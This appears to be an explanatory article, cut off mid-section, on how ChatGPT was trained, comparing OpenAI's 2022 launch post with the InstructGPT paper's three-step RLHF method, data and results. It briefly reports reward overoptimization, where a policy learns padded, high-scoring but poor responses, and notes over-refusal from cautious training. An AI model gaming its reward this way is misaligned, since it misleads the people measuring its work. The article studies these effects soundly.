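# How ChatGPT was trained: OpenAI's 2022 claim that it used InstructGPT's methods, and what it left out

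## The InstructGPT training method

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American AI company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. OpenAI published no research paper about it, and most of what it disclosed about the training is in two paragraphs of its launch post. OpenAI (2022) wrote there that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using "the same methods as InstructGPT", though "with slight differences in the data collection setup".

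InstructGPT was a family of models that OpenAI had presented earlier in 2022. The ChatGPT launch post linked the name to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a short summary from January, which noted that the InstructGPT models OpenAI sold to customers used a slightly different method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), published in March, gave the full account, including the data, formulas and results. To learn how OpenAI turned human ratings into a chatbot, readers therefore had to use a paper about another model, which OpenAI had built on an older base. If ChatGPT used strictly "the same methods", the paper's formulas also apply to ChatGPT. The numbers of prompts and labelers below describe InstructGPT, and the launch post gives no such numbers for ChatGPT.

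The paper also became the field's standard reference. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats the paper's three steps as the canonical recipe from around the time of ChatGPT's release. He says that recipes in 2026 have many more stages and use far more data.

### Where the method came from

In the InstructGPT paper, RLHF has three steps: training a language model to imitate human-written responses, training a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and adjusting the first model so that the second gives its responses higher scores. Learning from human preferences predates InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a reward supplied by the environment, but in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues had a person compare short clips of an agent's behavior and trained the agent on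 those choices, using simulated robots and Atari games. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. InstructGPT closely follows the summarization work but widens the task to almost any written instruction.

InstructGPT was built from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the internet, which is a different skill from following instructions. The InstructGPT paper illustrates the difference with examples the researchers picked, including a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, a plausible continuation of a page of writing exercises.

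### The labelers and the prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model responses, and the researchers compared both with their own judgments. Candidates also wrote responses to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and about three quarters were under 35.

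These labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high for such an open-ended task. It matches the 73% agreement among researchers in the summarization project. A second group, from the same vendors but hired without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, so the test evidently did not make labelers more consistent. It was meant to find people alert to harmful content. Because of cost, only one person judged most comparisons, so much of the disagreement went into the training data undetected.

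The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The instructions told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, and to reverse that order in the final evaluations. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave practical tips. The researchers attribute this to the priority they gave helpfulness in training.

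Most prompts came from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. They had typed the prompts to an early InstructGPT trained only on human-written responses. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. Over 96% of the data was in English. Labelers classified 45.6% of the customer prompts as requests for a piece of writing and only 8.4% as chat.

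### Step 1: supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model to imitate example responses. A labeler reads a prompt and writes the response that the model ought to give, which the paper calls a demonstration. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of that demonstration. As Park (2026), in *Post-Training of Large Language Models*, a lecture at Georgia Tech, points out, the loss is the one from pretraining and only the data change:

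$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the demonstration, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it.

The SFT dataset held 12,725 training prompts, usually rounded to 13,000. Labelers wrote 11,295 of them and customers only 1,430. The imbalance dates from the start of the project, when few people sent instructions to GPT-3 because it did not follow them well, so OpenAI had labelers invent some. The prompts were also less varied than the total suggests, because labelers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers sampled different examples to make several training items from it. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for labeler-written prompts and 88 for customer prompts.

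The researchers ran through this data 16 times. The usual measure of progress, loss on held-out demonstrations, stopped improving after the first pass, but human ratings and scores from the reward model described next kept rising with more passes. This procedure produced the SFT models in the paper's comparisons. For the reinforcement learning in step 3, the researchers trained separate starting models, with two passes over the demonstrations and 10% pretraining text mixed in.

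### Step 2: the reward model

Demonstrations give a model examples to copy, but no measure of how good its own responses are. A reward model provides that measure. It is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, instead of a prediction of the next token.

To train it, labelers looked at between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs and minimized this loss:

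$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

$K$ is the number of responses the labeler ranked. In each pair, $s_w$ is the reward model's score for the response the labeler preferred, and $s_l$ is its score for the other one. The sum covers every pair from one ranking, and the fraction in front makes it an average. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability.

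If the reward model scores the preferred response one point above the other, it predicts a $\sigma(1) \approx 73\%$ chance that a labeler would choose that response, and the loss for the pair is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores one point lower, the prediction falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Pairs that the model gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. The researchers therefore shifted the finished model's scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

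The training set for this step contained 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from labelers. The number of comparisons is much larger, because $K$ ranked responses contain $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Four responses make six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD), and nine make 36. Across all the prompts, that is about 199,000 to 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped the ties. Ouyang and colleagues describe the total only as an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts.

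People often confuse the number of prompts with the number of comparisons. Park, for instance, lists "33K preference comparisons". OpenAI's January summary makes this mistake easy because it describes comparisons "between two model outputs", which fits the earlier summarization work better than InstructGPT. A team repeating the work with 33,000 single comparisons would collect between a sixth and a thirty-sixth of the pairs.

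A ranking that yields 36 pairs holds much less information than 36 separate judgments would. When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one pool, each response appeared in as many as eight of them, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They then kept all pairs from a prompt together in one training step. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once.

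All the InstructGPT models, up to the largest at 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), were trained with a single reward model of 6 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, which mattered because the reward model was also the starting point for the value function in step 3. Using the larger model would also have required far more compute during reinforcement learning. In preliminary trials, the 6-billion-parameter model led to policies that were just as strong.

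Ouyang and colleagues describe the starting point for this reward model somewhat inconsistently. In the main text of the March version, they write that they started from the SFT model, while in the conference version they write that they fine-tuned GPT-3. They are most specific in an appendix, where they describe starting from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 already fine-tuned on public datasets such as reading-comprehension tests, "mostly for historical reasons". They report similar results from all these starting points, so the inconsistency matters little.

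To test how well a reward model predicts the choices of labelers it wasn't trained on, the researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group and 72.4% on labelers from the training groups. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model matched their choices about as often as they matched each other's.

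### Step 3: reinforcement learning with PPO

In the last step, the language model becomes a policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. In each episode, the policy writes one response to a customer's prompt, and the reward model scores it. This step used 31,144 prompts, all from customers and without human labels. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, or about eight responses per prompt. Lambert notes that the paper does not document whether these prompts overlap with those of the earlier steps.

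Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that turns scores into changes to the policy. John Schulman and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) to solve a specific problem, that an unconstrained update can change a policy far too much at once. For every token in a sampled response, PPO estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, meaning how much better things turned out than expected. The expectation comes from the value function, a further network that learns to predict the reward. PPO then maximizes

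$$E\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. InstructGPT's $\epsilon$ was 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising the probability improves the objective up to 0.12, and beyond that the clipped term stays flat, so the update has no reason to go further. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a cheap approximation to a trust region, a hard limit on the size of each update that older algorithms enforced with costlier mathematics.

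Clipping limits single updates, but thousands of small updates can still carry a policy a long way. The full InstructGPT objective therefore has two further terms:

$$J = E_{x,y}\left[s(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{z}\left[\ln \pi(z)\right]$$

Here $s(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The first average is over the policy's own responses to customer prompts, and the second is over passages from that training text.

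The part with $\beta$ is the KL penalty. Averaged over many responses, the logarithm in it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. InstructGPT's $\beta$ was 0.02. If the policy gives each token of a 100-token response 1.65 times the probability that the SFT model gave it, the logarithm is about 50 and the penalty is one point. A shift of this size gives a net gain only if the reward model scores the new response more than one point higher. In the worked example above, a one-point gap corresponds to a 73% preference.

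The penalty guards against overoptimization. A reward model only approximates human judgment, so a policy trained too hard to maximize its score will produce responses that score well but read badly. Park gives the example of a reward model that overvalues length; training then produces padded responses. Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, $\beta$, and asked people to rate the results. Ratings were poor with no penalty and at $\beta = 2$, where the policy could hardly change. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

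The part with $\gamma$ deals with a different problem. Plain PPO made the models worse at some standard academic tests, a cost that the researchers call an alignment tax. Their remedy was to keep training the policy on samples of GPT-3's pretraining text at the same time, eight for every episode, with $\gamma$ at 27.8. They named this variant PPO-ptx. It is the one that "InstructGPT" means in the paper unless the text says otherwise, and "PPO" there means the version with $\gamma$ at zero. For the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in the prompt, the scores were:

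| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension, F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage, F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense, accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

On the first three tests, scores fell mostly during reinforcement learning. Mixing in pretraining text reversed most of that decline, though scores on DROP and translation stayed below GPT-3's. On their smallest model, the researchers also tried a seemingly simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty, which also keeps the policy near its starting point. Even at 100 times the usual $\beta$, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing in pretraining text, by contrast, had little effect on how much labelers liked the responses.

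InstructGPT's training took far less computation than pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining the 175-billion-parameter model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second). Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the PPO-ptx run took 60.

Steps 2 and 3 can repeat. In each round, labelers rank responses from the current best policy, those rankings are used to train a new reward model, and that reward model is used to train a new policy. Repeating helps because a policy drifts during training toward kinds of response that the old rankings didn't cover, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. InstructGPT made limited use of repetition. Most of its comparison data came from SFT models and only some from PPO models, so its reward model was trained on relatively few rankings of the kind of text that reinforcement learning produces.

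### How well it worked

In the main test, labelers compared models' responses to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. GPT-3 does better when its prompt begins with a few examples of instructions and good answers (a few-shot prompt). When GPT-3 was prompted this way, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, with a margin of error of 4 points.

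Labelers also preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. This is the paper's most famous result, and writers sometimes give the wrong number for it. Park writes that 85% of evaluators preferred the 1.3-billion model, but that figure comes from the comparison between two models of equal size, and it is a percentage of comparisons rather than of people.

Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model is a better test of what reinforcement learning adds, because the SFT model had the same base model and the same labelers but did not learn from a reward model. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3 models.

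The labelers who judged these comparisons had also produced the training data, so the researchers repeated the test with labelers who had contributed none, to check whether InstructGPT had simply learned the first group's tastes. The new group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Customers had written the test prompts for an instruction-following model, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself gave much the same result, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse on them at the larger model sizes.

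## The launch post compared with the InstructGPT paper

The ChatGPT launch post describes the training methods in nine sentences, about 160 words in total, and a three-step diagram. In the first sentence, OpenAI (2022) states that it used InstructGPT's methods with slight changes to the data collection. The other eight sentences describe the whole process without marking which parts were new, so readers have to compare the post with the InstructGPT paper to find the differences.

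The launch post's acknowledgments name at least nine of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors, including the first author, Long Ouyang, and both team leads, Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe. By the time of the launch, "InstructGPT" could mean either the models in the paper or the ones on sale to customers, which OpenAI had trained slightly differently. The post fits the paper's models better, because it describes a reward model and PPO.

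### Conversations as demonstrations

For InstructGPT, a labeler wrote one response to one prompt. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI trainers wrote whole conversations "in which they played both sides", the user and the assistant. A trainer would make up a question, answer it as the assistant, and then continue as the user with a follow-up. The follow-up was new, but labelers had already made up questions for InstructGPT, writing about nine in ten of the prompts for its supervised fine-tuning.

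InstructGPT's data included some conversation, in the 8.4% of customer prompts that labelers classified as chat. The customer typed a transcript as a single prompt, usually with a description of the character the model should play, and stopped where that character's next line was due. Ouyang and colleagues give fictional examples modeled on real ones: a friendly assistant dealing with a canceled subscription, an enlightened Buddha, and Marv, a chatbot that answers questions reluctantly and sarcastically. Chat prompts averaged 386 tokens, compared with 83 for brainstorming. InstructGPT was therefore trained to some extent on continuing dialogues, in whatever character the customer described. ChatGPT's trainers always played "an AI assistant", so that character became the model's default and users didn't have to describe it.

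Supervised fine-tuning works on conversations without any change to the algorithm. A conversation with three assistant messages provides three responses to imitate, each with a longer history in front of it. The paper's loss extends naturally to

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_t \log p_\theta(a_{k,t} \mid u_1, a_1, \dots, u_k, a_{k,<t})$$

where $u_k$ is the user's $k$-th message, $a_k$ is the assistant's reply to it, $a_{k,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of that reply, and $n$ is the number of replies. With $n = 1$, this is the InstructGPT loss. OpenAI published no formula for ChatGPT, and it didn't say whether the model also learned to predict the user's messages.

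OpenAI also gave trainers "access to model-written suggestions" while they composed their responses. Ouyang and colleagues don't mention giving suggestions to InstructGPT's labelers. Suggestions save time, but they may also change what the model learns, because when a trainer accepts one, text that a model already tends to write becomes a demonstration.

The model-written suggestions available to ChatGPT's trainers could be an advantage. OpenAI lists among ChatGPT's limitations that supervised training can mislead a model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while the demonstration reflects what the trainer knows. For example, if a trainer knows the date of an obscure battle and writes it down, a model that never learned the date is trained to state dates it hasn't learned. A suggestion from a similar model is less likely to contain information that the model lacks,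 though it may contain an invented date that the trainer fails to catch. OpenAI didn't disclose which model wrote the suggestions, how often trainers used them or how heavily they edited them, so the size of either effect is unknown.

For this step, OpenAI mixed the new conversations with "the InstructGPT dataset", which it had converted to a dialogue format. That phrase most likely means the InstructGPT demonstrations, because it appears in the post's account of supervised fine-tuning, but it could also include the rankings.

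Plain instructions are simple to convert, since the prompt becomes the user's message and the demonstration becomes the assistant's reply. Other items fit less well. Labelers marked 17.9% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning prompts as continuation tasks, in which the model has to continue a text from its beginning. Such a prompt might be the opening line of a story, which would be an unusual message to send to an assistant. A chat prompt, which contains a transcript, could become either one long user message or a series of separate messages. OpenAI didn't explain how it handled these cases, or whether it dropped some of them.

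The launch post also didn't give the proportions of old and new data, so ChatGPT's starting model could have learned mostly from InstructGPT's demonstrations or mostly from new conversations. InstructGPT had 12,725 demonstration prompts. If OpenAI had simply added 3,000 new conversations, they would have made up about a fifth of the combined items, and 50,000 would have made up about four fifths.

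### Rankings taken from conversations

To train the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked a model-written message at random, sampled several alternatives to it and had trainers rank them.

As an invented example, suppose a trainer asks how to keep basil alive indoors, and the chatbot recommends a sunny windowsill. The trainer explains that the only window faces north, and the chatbot suggests moving the pot closer to the glass. The trainer asks whether a lamp would help, and the chatbot confirms that it would. The conversation now contains three model-written messages. The random choice falls on the advice to move the pot closer, and everything after that message drops out. The chatbot then gets the conversation up to the remark about the north-facing window and writes three more replies. With the original, there are four:

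- **A:** move the pot closer to the glass (the original)
- **B:** put the pot on a sunny windowsill
- **C:** use a grow lamp for about twelve hours a day
- **D:** grow mint, which tolerates shade better

The trainer ranks them C, D, A, B. Four responses make six pairs. Suppose that the reward model, partway through its training, gives A a score of 0.9, C 0.2, D −0.1 and B −0.4. With the paper's loss, the pairs come out as follows:

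| Preferred reply | Other reply | Score difference | Predicted chance of this preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | D | 0.3 | 57% | 0.55 |
| C | A | −0.7 | 33% | 1.10 |
| C | B | 0.6 | 65% | 0.44 |
| D | A | −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| D | B | 0.3 | 57% | 0.55 |
| A | B | 1.3 | 79% | 0.24 |

The reward model's average loss is 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving all four replies the same score. It puts four of the six pairs in the right order, but it overrates A, and the two pairs it gets wrong account for more than half of the loss. The next training step will tend to raise the scores of C and D and lower those of A and B, changing C and A the most.

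The example assumes that trainers ranked the original message together with the alternatives. OpenAI's sentence can also mean that they ranked only the alternatives, which would leave three responses and three pairs. The number of responses may have differed from InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine, while OpenAI describes ChatGPT's comparison data as "two or more model responses".

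Anthropic, another AI company, reported in an April 2022 paper that it had crowdworkers pick the better response at each step of a conversation. OpenAI's description suggests that its trainers instead ranked replies after the conversation, and only for a randomly chosen message. Choosing at random keeps trainers from selecting only the most striking failures. It also yields fewer rankings per conversation, unless OpenAI chose several messages from each one, which it didn't specify.

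A larger change is in who wrote the user's messages. Customers had supplied 80% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. Ouyang and colleagues list them among the groups whose preferences shaped the model, because their prompts determined what it practiced on. In ChatGPT's new comparison data, trainers chose the topics. The launch post's word "slight" understates this change, since people doing a paid task may ask for different things than customers do. The change may also have helped. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a labeler who only reads a prompt can misjudge what the customer wanted. Trainers who rank replies in their own conversations know what they meant, but OpenAI didn't say whether trainers ranked their own conversations or other people's.

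### Scoring a reply within a conversation

InstructGPT's reward model scored a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as $s(x,y)$. For ChatGPT, $x$ becomes the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message, and $y$ is the next reply. The reward model can keep the same design, and it still outputs a single number.

The same reply can now deserve very different scores depending on the conversation before it. "Yes, for about twelve hours a day" is a good answer to the question about the lamp and a useless one to the opening question about basil. Reply B in the example is sensible advice on its own, but it repeats what the chatbot has already recommended and ignores the north-facing window. A reward model can learn from rankings like this one that people dislike repetition, contradiction and forgetting. Rankings of replies to isolated prompts contain little evidence about these.

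The conversation also contains the chatbot's own earlier messages. InstructGPT's prompts were fixed before training, so changing the model changed only its responses. When a new version of a chatbot makes different mistakes, the trainers' follow-ups change too, so both the conversations ($x$) and the responses ($y$) in the old rankings become outdated. Collecting new rankings on the current model is therefore more useful for a chatbot than for a model that answers single prompts.

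A score for one reply doesn't measure how the conversation turns out. A clarifying question may lead to a much better answer later, but the trainer ranking it sees only the question and has to guess how much it would help. OpenAI lists as a limitation that its models usually guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking. Ranking single replies may be part of the cause, though OpenAI doesn't explain why this happens.

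In the InstructGPT paper, each reinforcement learning episode is one prompt and one response. ChatGPT could have been trained on conversations in the same way if each episode started from a stored conversation and the policy wrote only the next reply. Training on complete conversations would have required a person or another model to play the user during PPO. OpenAI mentions no such setup and says it used "the same methods", so one reply per episode is more likely.

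The InstructGPT models could process about 2,000 tokens at a time, and the researchers discarded prompts longer than 1,000. A conversation can pass that limit after a few long replies. OpenAI didn't give the corresponding limit for ChatGPT's training.

### "Several iterations of this process"

The launch post's methods section ends with "We performed several iterations of this process." "This process" could refer to PPO alone, to the cycle of rankings, reward model and PPO, or to the whole method, including new demonstrations.

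PPO alone is the least likely reading of "several iterations". Ouyang and colleagues do use "iteration" for one batch of 512 PPO episodes, but InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes amount to 500 such batches, too many to call "several". OpenAI could also have meant several complete PPO runs against the same reward model, but neither the post nor the paper describes such a procedure.

In the paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that the cycle "can be iterated continuously". Two details in the launch post fit this reading. The rankings came from conversations with "the chatbot", so a chatbot existed before the rankings did, presumably the supervised model in the first round. OpenAI also refers to "a reward model" early in the paragraph and "these reward models" later, which would make sense if each round produced one. Neither detail rules out that OpenAI also collected new demonstrations between rounds.

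If OpenAI did repeat the cycle several times, ChatGPT's training differed from InstructGPT's in degree. Most of InstructGPT's rankings were of text from supervised models, and later rounds on ChatGPT would have added rankings of text from models already trained with PPO. OpenAI could truthfully call this the same method, because the InstructGPT paper describes repetition as an option. For a team trying to reproduce ChatGPT, the number of rounds could still matter more than any difference OpenAI stated.

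The two documents also don't explain how one round leads into the next. A new policy could start from the previous policy or from the original supervised model. If it starts from the previous policy and the KL penalty is measured from there, the model can drift further in every round, whereas if each round returns to the supervised model, the penalty limits the total drift. A new reward model could be trained on all the rankings collected so far or only on the latest ones.

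OpenAI wrote that "we can fine-tune the model" with PPO, while the neighboring sentences are in the past tense. Taken alone, the phrase leaves slight doubt about whether OpenAI actually did this. But the methods section opens by saying that OpenAI trained this model with reinforcement learning, so loose wording is the more likely explanation.

### The base model

Below the methods paragraphs and the diagram, OpenAI said it fine-tuned ChatGPT from "a model in the GPT‑3.5 series" that finished training in early 2022. The paper's models started from the older GPT-3. OpenAI didn't count this among the differences, and strictly speaking it isn't a difference of method, since the same three steps work on any language model. OpenAI also didn't name the GPT-3.5 model, so readers can't tell from the post alone whether it started from a purely pretrained model, as it did for InstructGPT, or from one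 that had already had some fine-tuning.

Because the base model also changed, it is hard to tell whether the new data caused any improvement. The post contains one direct comparison, in which both models were asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepts the premise and says Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT points out that Columbus died in 1506, then imagines the visit anyway. Ouyang and colleagues had already reported that InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises. They suspected that its training data contained too few prompts with false premises, and proposed having people write some deliberately. ChatGPT's better answer could come from such prompts, from the dialogue data in general, from more rounds, from new instructions to trainers or from a better base model. One example, selected by OpenAI, isn't enough to tell which.

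### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI claimed that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, so the InstructGPT paper is a reasonable guide to any part of the algorithm that the launch post leaves out. But OpenAI also said that the data collection had changed, so the paper's numbers for labelers and datasets can't be used to infer ChatGPT's.

| Not in the launch post | InstructGPT paper | What "the same methods" implies for ChatGPT |
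|---|---|---|
| Number and identity of trainers | About 40 contractors | Nothing |
| Trainers' instructions | Helpfulness first | Nothing |
| Dataset sizes | 12,725 prompts for demonstrations, 33,207 for rankings | Nothing |
| Mixing ratio of old and new data | Does not apply | Nothing |
| Size and number of reward models | One, with 6 billion parameters | At least one, size unknown |
| PPO inputs | 31,144 customer prompts | Probably one reply per input, source unknown |
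| KL penalty | $\beta = 0.02$ | Probably used, strength unknown |
| Pretraining term | $\gamma = 27.8$ | Possibly used |
| Number of rounds | Not stated | Nothing; OpenAI gives only "several" |
| Model size | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters | Nothing, because the base model changed |
| Evaluation figures | Win rates and benchmark scores | Nothing |

ChatGPT's training more likely included the KL penalty than the pretraining term. Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty in both plain PPO and PPO-ptx, so it would be odd for OpenAI to call the methods the same if it had dropped the penalty. They used the pretraining term only in PPO-ptx. ChatGPT's training may well have included that term too, since PPO-ptx is the variant they normally call InstructGPT, but OpenAI names only "Proximal Policy Optimization" in the launch post.

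The rest of the post suggests that the trainers' instructions had changed, which the methods paragraphs don't mention. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first in the training data, and the researchers left refusals for later work. In January 2022, OpenAI called reliable refusal an open research problem. Ten months later, it introduced ChatGPT as a model that can "reject inappropriate requests". It said only that it had "made efforts" to achieve this, and that training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could answer, a side effect Ouyang and colleagues had also warned of. The new behavior probably required new instructions, new examples or both. OpenAI may have counted these among the "slight differences".

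Some of the instructions became public after the release. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes "reviewers", apparently the people OpenAI had earlier called AI trainers, who rate outputs according to the company's guidelines and meet with the company weekly. OpenAI quoted one rule, to refuse requests for illegal content, and published the part of the guidelines about political and controversial topics. According to Fortune (2023), these guidelines allow ChatGPT to give an argument for using more fossil fuels, but if a user asks for an argument for genocide or terrorist attacks, it should describe the arguments of historical people and movements and not argue in its own voice.

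Fortune also reported that the document dates from July 2022 and that OpenAI revised it in December, shortly after the launch. Trainers therefore probably had rules about what to decline months before the release, and such rules clearly depart from putting helpfulness first. Because of the December revision, though, the published text can't show which rules applied to the original model. OpenAI has since published a fuller set of rules on desired model behavior, which *Introducing the Model Spec* presents as guidelines for the researchers and AI trainers who work on RLHF.

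Less has become public about the trainers. In February 2023, OpenAI said it was working to share aggregated demographic information about its reviewers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers have documented, summarized the InstructGPT paper's details on hiring, screening and demographics, but found no further information for GPT-4 or later work.

In the launch post, OpenAI credits RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gives no figures, which limits what readers can conclude about how well the method worked. Ouyang and colleagues reported more modest results for toxicity in the InstructGPT paper. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, and had no advantage without that request. OpenAI also did not publish a comparison of ChatGPT with a model that had only supervised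 fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell from the post how much of the chatbot's quality came from PPO.

The launch post is still online, now under a banner stating that ChatGPT "has evolved substantially since then". The banner limits the post's description of the training methods to the November 2022 model but doesn't correct that description. OpenAI's newer explanations are broader and less specific. The help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists stages such as pretraining and post-training and names human trainers as one source of information.

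### How academic papers filled the gaps

Some researchers have described ChatGPT's training using details from the InstructGPT paper. In *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?*, an article on language models in chemical engineering, Venkatasubramanian and Chakraborty (2024) write that contractors ranked "four to nine outputs" to train ChatGPT's reward model, a range that comes from the InstructGPT paper. They add that KL divergence kept ChatGPT's updates within bounds, which is probably true but inferred from the same paper. In their introduction, they also call the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 the model behind ChatGPT, which contradicts the launch post. *ChatGPT in education* also wrongly gives GPT-3 as the base model at ChatGPT's first release.

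Others distinguished between the two models more carefully. In *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow*, Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) asked 15 radiologists to judge medical reports that ChatGPT had simplified. Their background section attributes the three training steps to InstructGPT and correctly names the newer base model as a major difference. It also calls the two training setups "nearly identical", which repeats OpenAI's estimate of how small the changes were. Outsiders couldn't check that estimate at the time. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), first notes that ChatGPT's technical details aren't public but are similar to InstructGPT's. It then describes the three steps under InstructGPT's name, so readers can see that they belong to a different model.

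## What the people who built ChatGPT said later

Several people who worked on ChatGPT have described its training in interviews, one of them shortly before the launch. They give more of the project's history than OpenAI's launch post did and mention at least one change that OpenAI left out, but they give almost no numbers.

John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder and the first author of the PPO paper, has said the most about how ChatGPT was trained. Manke, who interviewed him for the University of California, Berkeley, writes that he led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. He also coauthored the InstructGPT paper, but he told the podcaster Robin Chauhan that he wasn't a core contributor and had mostly helped with the infrastructure and details of the reinforcement learning. He therefore knew less about InstructGPT's labeling than about ChatGPT's development, which he saw first-hand.

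### Schulman before the launch

Chauhan interviewed Schulman in autumn 2022 for TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. Schulman talked about InstructGPT and about WebGPT, a 2021 project in which OpenAI trained a language model to answer questions using a web browser. He didn't mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI hadn't announced yet.

Schulman said that the quality of the human data often matters more than details of the algorithm. He worried less about random disagreement between raters than about biases they share, because a large noisy dataset can be as good as a small clean one. For example, people often prefer longer answers, and a model trained on their choices becomes wordy unless raters are told to reward brevity. Collecting more rankings from the same raters would only make the reward model learn this bias more precisely.

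The instructions were also becoming a problem, because Schulman's team kept adding rules for particular situations until the manuals were "pretty unwieldy". A WebGPT rater could spend half an hour comparing two answers, but the training used only the final choice, which is one bit of information. OpenAI also collected separate ratings for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, but using them barely improved the results. Raters can provide more information by ranking more answers, since a strict ranking of four can carry up to $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits. In the launch post, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT's trainers ranked two or more answers.

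Schulman also explained why OpenAI's method suited single answers better than conversations. He called it a contextual bandit problem, which is reinforcement learning with only one step: a query comes in, the model responds, and the response gets a reward. If raters could score a conversation only once it was over, he said, "exactly the same methodology" wouldn't work. Developers would probably have to train a Q function, which estimates the eventual reward of an action:

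$$Q(x,y) = E[R \mid x, y]$$

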